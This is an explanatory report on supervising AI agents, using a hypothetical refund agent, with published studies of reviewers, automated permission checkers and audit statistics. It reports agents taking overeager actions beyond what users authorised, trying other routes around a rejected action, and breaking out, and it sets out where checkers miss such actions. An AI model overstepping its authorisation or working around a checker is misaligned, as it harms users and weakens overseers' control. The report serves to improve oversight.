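The retailer can check whether reviewers are losing skill by having each one investigate a few cases a month from the original records, without the agent's file, and tracking whether their accuracy falls over time. The exercise also gives reviewers practice, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, along with breaks and rotation between tasks.

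### What a case file should contain

An agent's full record of its work is usually too long to check, but a short summary can hide a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, people reviewed a long log of the agent's steps. Ten of 12 attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart on the screen held two.

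The second study compared three summaries of finished work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The third study tested an interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 people per study, these results are only suggestive, but they give no reason to expect that a better display alone would solve the problem.

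Explanations can also mislead. The EDPS report describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from an AI. Their accuracy fell when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

For a missing parcel, a useful file would contain:

- the decision the reviewer has to make, the deadline and the reason for escalation
- each condition for a refund, with the evidence for and against it
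- the original courier scan, delivery photograph and customer messages, not just the agent's account of them
- what the agent assumed, and what it looked for but could not find
- what will happen if the reviewer pays or refuses, and whether anyone can reverse it
- a check that could prove the agent wrong, such as comparing the location of the delivery scan with the customer's address

The last item is included because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran generic checks but often failed to look for the evidence that would expose the particular defect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend making consequences and reversibility clear. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests.

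The case file should leave out personal details that are irrelevant to the decision. The EDPS's 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends masking unnecessary sensitive data. In a refund case, this protects the customer's privacy and removes some opportunities for bias.

### Recording the reviewer's view first

The list omits the agent's proposed answer and its confidence because a reviewer who sees "refuse, 92%" before reading the evidence will probably start from that answer. The EDPS checklist, however, calls for confidence scores. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. According to the EDPS report, some radiology clinics encourage doctors to make an initial judgement before they see the AI's.

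For refunds, the procedure could have four steps:

1. The reviewer reads the file and records "pay" or "refuse".
2. The software shows the agent's proposal and confidence.
3. If the two differ, the reviewer looks again at the evidence in dispute and makes a final decision, with a short reason.
4. The software stores the initial view, the agent's proposal and the final decision.

This record shows whether a reviewer agreed with the agent independently or switched to its answer after seeing it. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the agent in 300 cases and switch to its answer in 120 of them. If an audit finds that the agent was right in 90 of those 120, seeing its proposal helped. If the agent was right in only 30, the proposal caused 90 mistakes and prevented 30, and the retailer should consider hiding it altogether.

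If the procedure added one minute to each review, 1,000 cases would take about 117 hours instead of 100. Fifteen reviewers would then be busy 97% of the time, and cases would wait a long time. The retailer would need two or three more reviewers, or could use the procedure only for refusals and account closures. The procedure also suits some decisions better than others. A developer has to see a command to judge whether to run it, but could first state what the task requires the agent to change.

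### Authority and time to disagree

A reviewer who sees a mistake must also be able to correct it. The EDPS report adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and others. For each condition, the table gives a way it can fail and a test for the refund team.

| Condition | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A means to intervene | Rejecting takes a form and approving takes one click | Time both, and have a reviewer try to stop the agent |
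| Relevant information | The file contains only the agent's summary | Ask a reviewer to decide from the file, then from the original records |
| Freedom to override | Managers question every rejection | Compare override rates between managers and ask reviewers in private |
| Suitable intentions | Bonuses depend on speed or on refunds refused | Check what the team's targets reward |

Two public programmes illustrate the last two failures. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined their level of support. Advisers had the authority to change a job seeker's category, but the EDPS report describes heavy workloads, little training and local managers who discouraged or banned changes. In Australia, staff were responsible for checking the debt notices that the Robodebt system produced between 2016 and 2019. Management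 set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The retailer should therefore write down when it expects reviewers to disagree with the AI. For instance, it could tell them to reject a refusal if the courier's record is the only evidence against the customer.

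Reviewers need time to use their authority. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a requirement that reviewers have no other tasks while they review. It also includes "stop-the-line" authority, which allows any operator to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. A refund reviewer who finds five wrong refusals based on the same courier code should be able to stop all refusals that rely on it. Similarly, Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. Otherwise the agent may try another way to reach the result the person meant to prevent.

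A low override rate does not by itself show whether reviewers are checking cases carefully. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its assessment in 95% of cases. They might have checked carefully and agreed, or hardly checked at all. An organisation can tell which only if it knows the right answer in some of the cases.

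### Test cases in the queue

One way to test reviewers is to plant cases whose right answers are already known. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS report recommends this system as a model, and Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output. They suggest that reviewers who miss errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

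Each day, the retailer could plant 20 known errors among its 1,000 escalations, using old cases with the names and dates changed. Reviewing them would take two hours and cost $80. The software must keep these cases separate from the payment system so that test decisions never affect real customers' payments.

Over a five-day week, the team would see 100 of these errors. If it normally caught 80%, its weekly rate would usually fall between 72% and 88%. An individual reviewer would see about 40 errors in 30 working days, and a reviewer who also normally caught 80% could score from about 68% to 92% by chance. Weekly results are therefore useful for judging the team but not individual reviewers.

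The difficulty of the planted errors matters as much as their number. A $9,000 refund for a pair of socks tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention, so the retailer should include subtle errors, such as a delivery photograph of the wrong door. It should also plant some correct proposals, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

Planting errors to test reviewers is most valuable where real errors are rare. If the agent proposed ten account closures a day and 1% were wrong, reviewers would see a wrongful closure about once every ten days and could easily stop expecting one. Planting one a day would keep them alert. But the test results would come from reviewers who see errors often, and would overstate how well they'd do if the tests stopped.

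Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to score well on the measure. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and using the results mainly for training would reduce both problems. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only where they don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

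### Second readings

The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to check high-stakes decisions independently. The second person can work in sequence, by reviewing the first person's decision, or in parallel, without knowing what the first decided. Sequential review makes the first reviewer accountable to the second, but the second may simply accept the first's decision, just as the first may have accepted the AI agent's.

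If two people read the same case and each misses 20% of errors, together they would miss 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. The real figure would be higher, because both can believe the same misleading courier record. If each caught only 13.6% of errors, together they would catch at most about 25%, even if their mistakes were unrelated, so adding a second reader can't make a very weak review process effective.

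A second reading costs another $4 a case. If the first reviewer is wrong on 5% of group C cases, the remaining expected loss is only $2 a case, so a second reading isn't worth paying for. For account closures, if the first review still let through a wrongful closure in 2% of cases, at $2,000 each, the expected loss would be $40 a case. A second reader who caught half of these errors would save $20 a case, which is more than the reading costs. The retailer would also need a rule for disagreements, such as leaving the account open until a manager decides.

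### When the agent should make no proposal

The EDPS checklist, a self-assessment aid for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance, includes a warning that applies directly to group C. The EDPS considers a system's design deficient if the system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and advises against deploying it until the design is fixed. An agent whose proposals are wrong 30% of the time seems to fit that description.

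For group C, the retailer could have the agent gather the records and set out the conditions for a refund without proposing an answer. Reviewers would lose a suggestion that is right 70% of the time, but they could no longer approve one out of habit.

To choose between the two arrangements, the retailer could show reviewers the proposal in a random half of cases for two weeks. Other reviewers would audit 500 cases from each half without seeing the first decision. The audit would cost $4,000, as much as one day's reviews. If about 5% of decisions were wrong, it would reliably detect a difference in error rate of about four percentage points between the halves.

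## Putting an automated checker before the human reviewer

An *automated checker* is a second model that evaluates an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the checker approves, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent has to find another way or a person has to decide. People review only the cases the checker can't settle, so they can spend longer on each one.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests for approval to an automated checker instead of the user. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where it can read files and run local commands but can't use the network or edit files outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The checker reviewed the other 720 and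 denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the checker, users would have received all 720 requests. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent checking its own actions is optimised to finish the task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle. A separate checker only has to decide whether the action should run.

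A checker could help the retailer with group B, where reviewing all 2,000 requests a day costs more than the 140 mistakes. Suppose a checker flags 60% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct decisions. Reviewing the 84 mistakes and 93 correct decisions it flags would cost $708 a day and, if reviewers judged every case correctly, prevent $3,360 in losses. The agent would be right in about 53% of the 177 flagged cases, far below the 0.90 threshold, and in about 97% of the other 1,823. The retailer would need about three more reviewers to handle the flagged cases.

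### Three routes through auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three routes an action can take:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, along with specific actions the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because developers can review and undo them through version control.
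3. Everything else goes to the checker, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The second route makes file edits supervised decisions, as long as the developer looks at them. Auto mode also suspends very broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the checker.

The checker works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Any action it allows runs immediately. If it flags an action, the checker reviews the same material in a second stage, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally. The second stage can release an action that the first stopped, but it does not review actions that the first allowed.

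### What the checker sees

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It withholds tool output to guard against prompt injection. A separate scanner looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads and warns the agent about them.

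When Anthropic also gave the checker the explanations and tool output, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Google made a similar choice for the browsing agent in Chrome, whose checker receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

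Withholding tool output can leave the checker unable to tell what an action will affect. For example, a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* measured this effect with nine models. Even when the request clearly stated which jobs the agent could cancel, the checkers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without tool output and 4% with it.

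One compromise is to have trusted software look up the missing fact. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now looks for unsaved work itself before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the checker. The retailer's payment service could likewise look up who placed an order and how much they paid.

The retailer can't copy the rest of the design directly. A Claude Code user usually has the authority to approve what the agent does, so their messages help show what is allowed. A customer asking for a refund has no such authority, so the retailer's checker should take its rules from the refund policy and treat the customer's message as a claim to test.

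### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions. A false alarm is a harmless action the checker blocked, and a miss is a dangerous action it allowed.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
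| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised, as in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic took its 52 examples from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage stops, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. Whether it is worth using depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much each kind of error costs. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the second stage would remove about 8,100 false alarms and let through about ten more dangerous actions. It would be worth using if a missed dangerous action cost less than about 780 times as much as a false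 alarm. If a false alarm wastes $1 of someone's time, that limit is about $780, which covers much routine coding but not a deleted customer database. For actions that could do more damage, a designer could send everything the first stage flags to a person.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions in an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous tasks.

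Anthropic has changed the checker since March, so these figures may not describe the current version. Anthropic reports that the checker's miss rate on synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the systems it protects.

### Why a blocked action goes back to the agent first

When the checker blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not try to get around the block. Asking the user each time would bring back many of the interruptions the checker was meant to remove, and the agent can often solve the problem alone. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

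This also limits the disruption from false alarms. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless actions would have about two, and each would usually require only a retry.

The system turns to the user after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Three in a row suggest that the agent is stuck or keeps pursuing something the user may not want, and the session limit catches problems that build up more slowly. If false alarms were independent, the chance of the checker blocking three given harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million with both stages, but one in 1,600 with the first stage alone. With only the first stage, false alarms would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because a checker that doesn't recognise a company's server may block every attempt to use it. In that case the user can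 supply the missing information.

These limits suit a coding session better than a refund desk. At the same rate, an agent handling 10,000 requests a day would have about 40 false alarms, so false alarms alone would exceed a daily limit of 20 and stop the agent every day. The retailer could instead escalate any request after three blocks, and pause the agent if the share of blocked actions rose well above normal.

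When nobody is available, a blocked agent can stop or carry on with other work. In March, Claude Code ended unattended sessions that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

A checker helps only if its findings reach something that can stop the agent. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge graded 220 test conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125, but the system's pass-or-fail gate reported no failures. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, and nobody had connected it to the judge's grades. The judge's form also had no category for mistakes with the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about these mistakes under "brand voice".

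### Comparing flagged sessions

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's checker caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but those commands were planted. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the harm done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

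Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose which method to use, so the comparison wasn't randomised. If developers kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would contain more harm even if the two methods were equally safe. The bias could also favour manual approval, if the most careful developers preferred it.

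The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it could mislead if the safety systems flagged one mode more often than the other. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the number it graded. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but a convincing test would assign users to each mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

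### Sending confident cases to clinicians

Auto mode usually brings in the user because of repeated blocks. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental healthcare system that can call in a human clinician because a case is dangerous. The system arranges AI agents in three tiers modelled on a hospital's hierarchy, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent that assesses a case gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that assessment, its reasons, and whether the case should go higher. One agent's request is enough to start an escalation, although the next tier can send the case back.

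Kim and colleagues found that the agents were more confident in the cases they sent to clinicians than in those they did not send. When their confidence was above 90%, they had usually rated the case as high or critical risk. The confidence refers to the risk assessment, so an agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger has a good reason to call a doctor. A rule that escalated only doubtful cases would leave that patient's case with the software.

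The refund agent needs to make the same distinction. It may assign a 99% probability that the retailer owes a refund to a customer whose heater caught fire. The refund is an easy decision, but someone at the company needs to be told about the fire.

The evidence from clinicians is thin. Six doctors assessed the system on 20 triage scenarios. They agreed moderately on whether human oversight had been necessary (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but very little on whether the system's final recommendations were appropriate (0.26). Feedback from doctors raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, which on 20 scenarios would be four more handled correctly.

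In benchmark tests, removing the first tier of agents reduced safety the most, and putting the strongest models in that tier worked about as well as using them in every tier. This is probably because nobody looks again at a case the first tier has settled. Designers should therefore be wary of saving money on the first check. Auto mode can still use a quick first stage because that stage leans towards blocking.

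### Errors that the agent and checker share

A checker can't catch a mistake that it would also make. Suppose the agent and the checker each decide group B's 2,000 requests separately, and each is wrong 7% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about ten requests a day. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for mistakes that are related:

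share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. In their tests of 15 models on true and false claims, the correlation between the models' answers was about 0.25. At that level, the agent and the checker would both be wrong on about 42 requests a day, four times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

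Choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. Gorbett and colleagues also used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family. The models were judging fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more closely related when one model checks another's work.

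A stronger checker won't help much if the checker and the agent are missing the same information. In *Explicit authorization scope*, 132 of the 143 actions that exceeded the user's authority broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved.

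Adding a sentence that stated the limits cut the miss rates of three products' checkers from 67–92% to 8–26% and also reduced false alarms. Agents given the same sentence from the start proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so the sentences omitted nothing, and real instructions will be less complete. Still, the retailer should probably improve its written refund policy before it pays for a better checker.

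A checker may also approve an action that breaks a rule it was given because other factors outweigh the rule. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. This is another reason to enforce absolute limits, such as the cap on refunds, in ordinary software.

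### When a person should still approve directly

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to its configuration guide, a user can write a rule that requires their approval for a particular command, and Claude Code applies that rule before it consults the checker. Chrome's agent is designed to pause for the user before it completes a purchase, makes a payment or sends a message, even though a checker also vets its actions.

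For the retailer, the clearest case is closing an account. At a 1% error rate, wrongful closures cost an average of $20 per proposal. A checker that missed 17% of them would reduce this to $3.40, slightly less than the $4 price of a human review. Replacing the reviewer would therefore save money only if the miss rate stayed close to 17%, a figure that comes from 52 coding actions. At a miss rate of 30%, the remaining loss would be $6, and at the 81% found on ambiguous tasks, it would be $16.20. The retailer has too few closures to measure the rate itself.

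Even an accurate checker would have no authority to close an account, and it couldn't provide the human decision that the law may require. The retailer can still use a checker to reject weak proposals early, as long as every closure it approves goes to a person.

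## Monitoring the decisions that no one approves first

The refund agent settles the 9,000 requests a day in groups A and B without waiting for approval, and it gets about 210 of them wrong. The retailer accepts this because reviewing every case would cost more than the mistakes do. The retailer still has to notice if the number of mistakes rises, and to correct the ones it finds in time.

### Where evidence of mistakes comes from

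| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alerts | Sudden changes, such as a jump in payments | Mistakes that look like ordinary decisions | Minutes |
| Audit samples | Common mistakes of every kind, and how common they are | Rare mistakes | Hours to days |
| Complaints and reversals | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments, and customers who give up | Days to weeks |
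| Later outcomes | Mistakes that events expose, such as a "missing" parcel that the customer later sends back | Cases where nothing more happens | Weeks to months |

Live alerts are the quickest form of monitoring, but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as unusual. The retailer could set one to go off when payments in an hour reach twice their normal level, or when the same card receives five refunds in a day. A wrong $40 refund that looks like any other would trigger neither. Alerts can also miss new kinds of failure. The Next Web pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had learned of their agents' breakouts from manual audits and outside researchers, never from automated detection.

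Complaints take no effort to collect, but they are one-sided. Suppose half of the 210 mistakes are wrong refusals and 40% of those customers complain. The retailer would hear about 42 mistakes a day and probably none of the 105 wrong payments, since few people report receiving too much money. Surveys have a similar bias. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of practitioners at three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One participant expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they were unhappy.

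Later events can show whether a decision was right in cases where an auditor could only guess, for example when a courier admits losing a parcel. But this evidence arrives too late to stop a run of mistakes, and in many cases there is none.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs, and need to supervise it while it works. They have a point about mistakes that leave no trace in the result. An agent might open another customer's records while issuing a correct refund, and an auditor who looked only at the payment would miss it. The retailer can't have people watch 9,000 refunds as they happen, but it can set alerts on the agent's actions as well as its payments, and give auditors the log of each case they check.

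### The missing-label problem

When a reviewer decides a case, the retailer also gets a *label*, a judgement of what the right answer was. If reviewers see only escalated cases, they produce 1,000 labels a day for group C and none for groups A and B. The agent's error rate in group A could rise from 1% to 3%, adding 140 mistakes a day, and the review records would not show it.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that it arises because the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from the system that people want to improve.

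The agent's confidence can't make up for the missing labels, because the retailer would need labels from groups A and B to find out whether that confidence is justified. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this objection to methods that rely on an algorithm's assessment of itself. It also explains why the usual statistical corrections fail. They use labelled cases to represent similar unlabelled ones, which works only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label, and the kinds that the agent is confident about and never escalates have no chance.

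*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) shows how a margin of error can mislead when it leaves out the decisions made by software. In its experiments, software labelled the texts it was confident about, people read some of the rest, and the researchers estimated a total in dollars. The margin of error covered only the texts left for people. In three of 30 trials at one setting, the software labelled every text, so the margin shrank to zero and the estimate looked certain although nobody had checked any of the labels. One remedy the paper gives is to audit a random sample of the texts labelled by the software too.

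Lykouris and Weng address the problem in content moderation by sending some posts to reviewers to get labels that the algorithm can learn from. The algorithm estimates how much it could lose on future posts of the same type if it misjudges that type now. If that loss is large enough, the post goes to a special queue, which reviewers handle before the ordinary one. The special queue holds only one post at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' hours.

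The retailer could do this for new products, where a few labels would teach it a lot. It would still need random audits of everything else, because posts or refunds chosen for being uncertain don't represent the rest. It would also need to sample the requests that an automated checker passes, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. If a checker flags 84 of group B's 140 mistakes, the other 56 are among the 1,823 requests it passes, and the retailer can estimate how many mistakes it missed only by sampling those requests.

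### What 300 audits a day can show

Suppose auditors check 300 of the 9,000 decisions each day, chosen at random. With an error rate p of 2.3%, they should find about seven mistakes. The usual approximation for a 95% range is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of audits. For 300 audits it gives ±1.7 percentage points, so one day's result is compatible with anything from about 60 to 360 mistakes a day. Five days of audits narrow the range to about ±0.8 points, and 20 days to ±0.4.

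Smaller samples can only rule out very bad performance. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that find studies of human-AI collaboration and extract their results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three steps, which they call a sanity check, not a formal reliability study. They also built an auditing agent that drew its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of screening decisions and 83% of full-text reviews, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes among the extracted results. But if one paper in ten had contained such an error, a sample of 30 would still have missed them all about 4% of the time. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was wrong, either. In the full-text reviews, it arose where the auditing agent couldn't open the paper.

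Human auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked 2% of the refund agent's correct decisions as errors, they would add about six false errors a day to the seven real ones, nearly doubling the agent's measured error rate. A second person should therefore confirm each error before anyone counts it. With only about 13 to check each day, this would take little time.

Managers can also mislead themselves by checking the results every afternoon and stopping the audit once the range looks good, because the ±1.7-point range is valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) instead uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that remain valid however often people look and whenever they stop. These are wider than ordinary ranges at any single moment, but they suit an audit with no planned end.

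### Noticing that the error rate has changed

A control chart separates a real change from ordinary variation. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, plots each day's result against an alarm line, usually three standard deviations (three sigma) from the average. The retailer averages seven errors a day, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.023 × 0.977), or about 2.6. The alarm line is therefore just under 15, and the daily count would cross it by chance about one day in 200.

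If the agent's error rate doubled, auditors would find 14 errors on a typical day, just under the chart's threshold of 15. The count would reach 15 on only about 43% of days, and nearly a fifth of the time it would stay below the threshold for three days in a row. Meanwhile, the extra mistakes would cost $8,400 a day.

Adding up results over several days makes the change much easier to detect. Over five days, auditors would expect 35 errors at the normal rate, and the alarm line would be about 52. At double the rate, they would expect 70 errors, and the total would cross the line about 98% of the time.

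The retailer could spot a rise in errors before a five-day period ends by using a cumulative-sum (*cusum*) chart. SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* explains that each point on a cusum chart uses all the samples so far, while a point on a Shewhart chart uses one. The retailer would keep a running total, adding each day's errors, subtracting 10, and resetting the total to zero if it became negative. On normal days the total would tend to fall back to zero. If auditors found 14, 12 and 14 errors on successive days, it would rise from zero to 4, 6 and then 10. An alarm set at 10 would sound on the third day, although no single day had reached 15 errors.

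Cusum charts come from manufacturing, where *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) says people use them mainly to detect gradual shifts. The international standard for them, ISO's *Control charts*, also suits yes-or-no results in services, such as whether a refund was correct. The retailer would gain most from using them to detect gradual shifts. If errors rose by half, the daily audit would cross the Shewhart line only about one day in nine, but 20 days of audits together would almost certainly reveal the change.

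Auditors can also recognise a pattern that barely changes the audit count. Suppose a courier introduces a new code for "left with neighbour" and the agent reads it as "delivered to customer". Sixty requests a day contain the code, and the agent wrongly refuses 40 of them. The audit count would rise only from about 7 to 8.3 a day, but over five days auditors would see about seven wrong refusals with the same code. They should record the cause of each mistake, because seven mistakes with one cause need action sooner than seven unrelated ones.

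### Checking group B more often

Group B contains 2,000 of the 9,000 decisions but 140 of the 210 mistakes. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 67 decisions from group B. If the retailer drew 150 from each group, auditors would find about 12 mistakes a day instead of seven, for the same $1,200. The range around the overall error rate would narrow slightly, to ±1.5 points, and the range for group B would narrow from ±6 points to ±4.

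Auditors would also detect changes in group B sooner. If its error rate doubled, auditors checking 150 cases would find enough errors to cross group B's own alarm line on about 63% of days. With the simple random sample and a single chart for both groups, they would find enough to cross that chart's line on about 20% of days.

Each group's error rate then has to count in proportion to the group's size. Twelve errors in 300 audits suggest a rate of 4%, which is too high because the sample contains too many group B cases. Weighting the 1% error rate by 7,000 cases and group B's 7% rate by 2,000 cases gives the correct overall rate of 2.3%.

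*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) did this for labels on 1,400 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. Two reviewers independently checked 90 tasks without seeing the existing labels, and the sample deliberately included more of the doubtful kinds. They found two wrong labels, or 2.2% of the sample. Both were in a category that made up 25 of the 90 sampled tasks but only 149 of the full 1,400, so weighting by category size gave an estimated error rate of 0.85%. The researchers didn't treat that figure as an upper limit, because categories with no observed errors could still contain some. For example, reviewers found no errors among 40 tasks labelled consistent, but even an error rate of 7% would produce that result about one time in 20.

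Group A still needs its 150 audits. Without continued checks, the retailer would not know that group A is 99% accurate, and a small rise in its error rate would affect many customers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people at AI companies understand the work their systems produce. It gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine but recommends choosing some cases at random or by group, so that results remain comparable over time.

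Whether the audit is worth its price depends on how often the agent's error rate rises. If staff could reverse all 12 mistakes they found each day, they would recover $480 of the audit's $1,200 daily cost, leaving a net cost of about $263,000 a year. That is roughly what 31 days of doubled errors would cost. A retailer whose agent, products and customers seldom change could reasonably check fewer cases.

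### Mistakes too rare for a sample

Suppose one decision in 10,000 sends a customer's personal data to a stranger. An audit of 10% of decisions would turn up this mistake about once every 100,000 decisions, by which time the agent would have made it about ten times. At 9,000 decisions a day, that would take about 11 days, and the audit would cost $3,600 a day.

The chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the failure rate. If a quarter of cases fail, as in an example from *Comprehension Audits*, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If one in 10,000 fails, a 99% chance takes about 46,000 audits, or five months at 300 a day.

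To catch rare and serious mistakes, the retailer should therefore check every decision for those specific mistakes. For example, ordinary software can compare the address on each outgoing message with the address on the order. The retailer can test this check with planted cases, just as it tests reviewers. If no reliable check exists and the harm would be severe, the action should always wait for a person's approval.

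### Do experienced users supervise well?

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks something or the user stops it.

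Anthropic interprets the two increases as a shift from approving actions to watching the work. That is plausible, but the study gives other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually changing a setting. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who gave up after 20.

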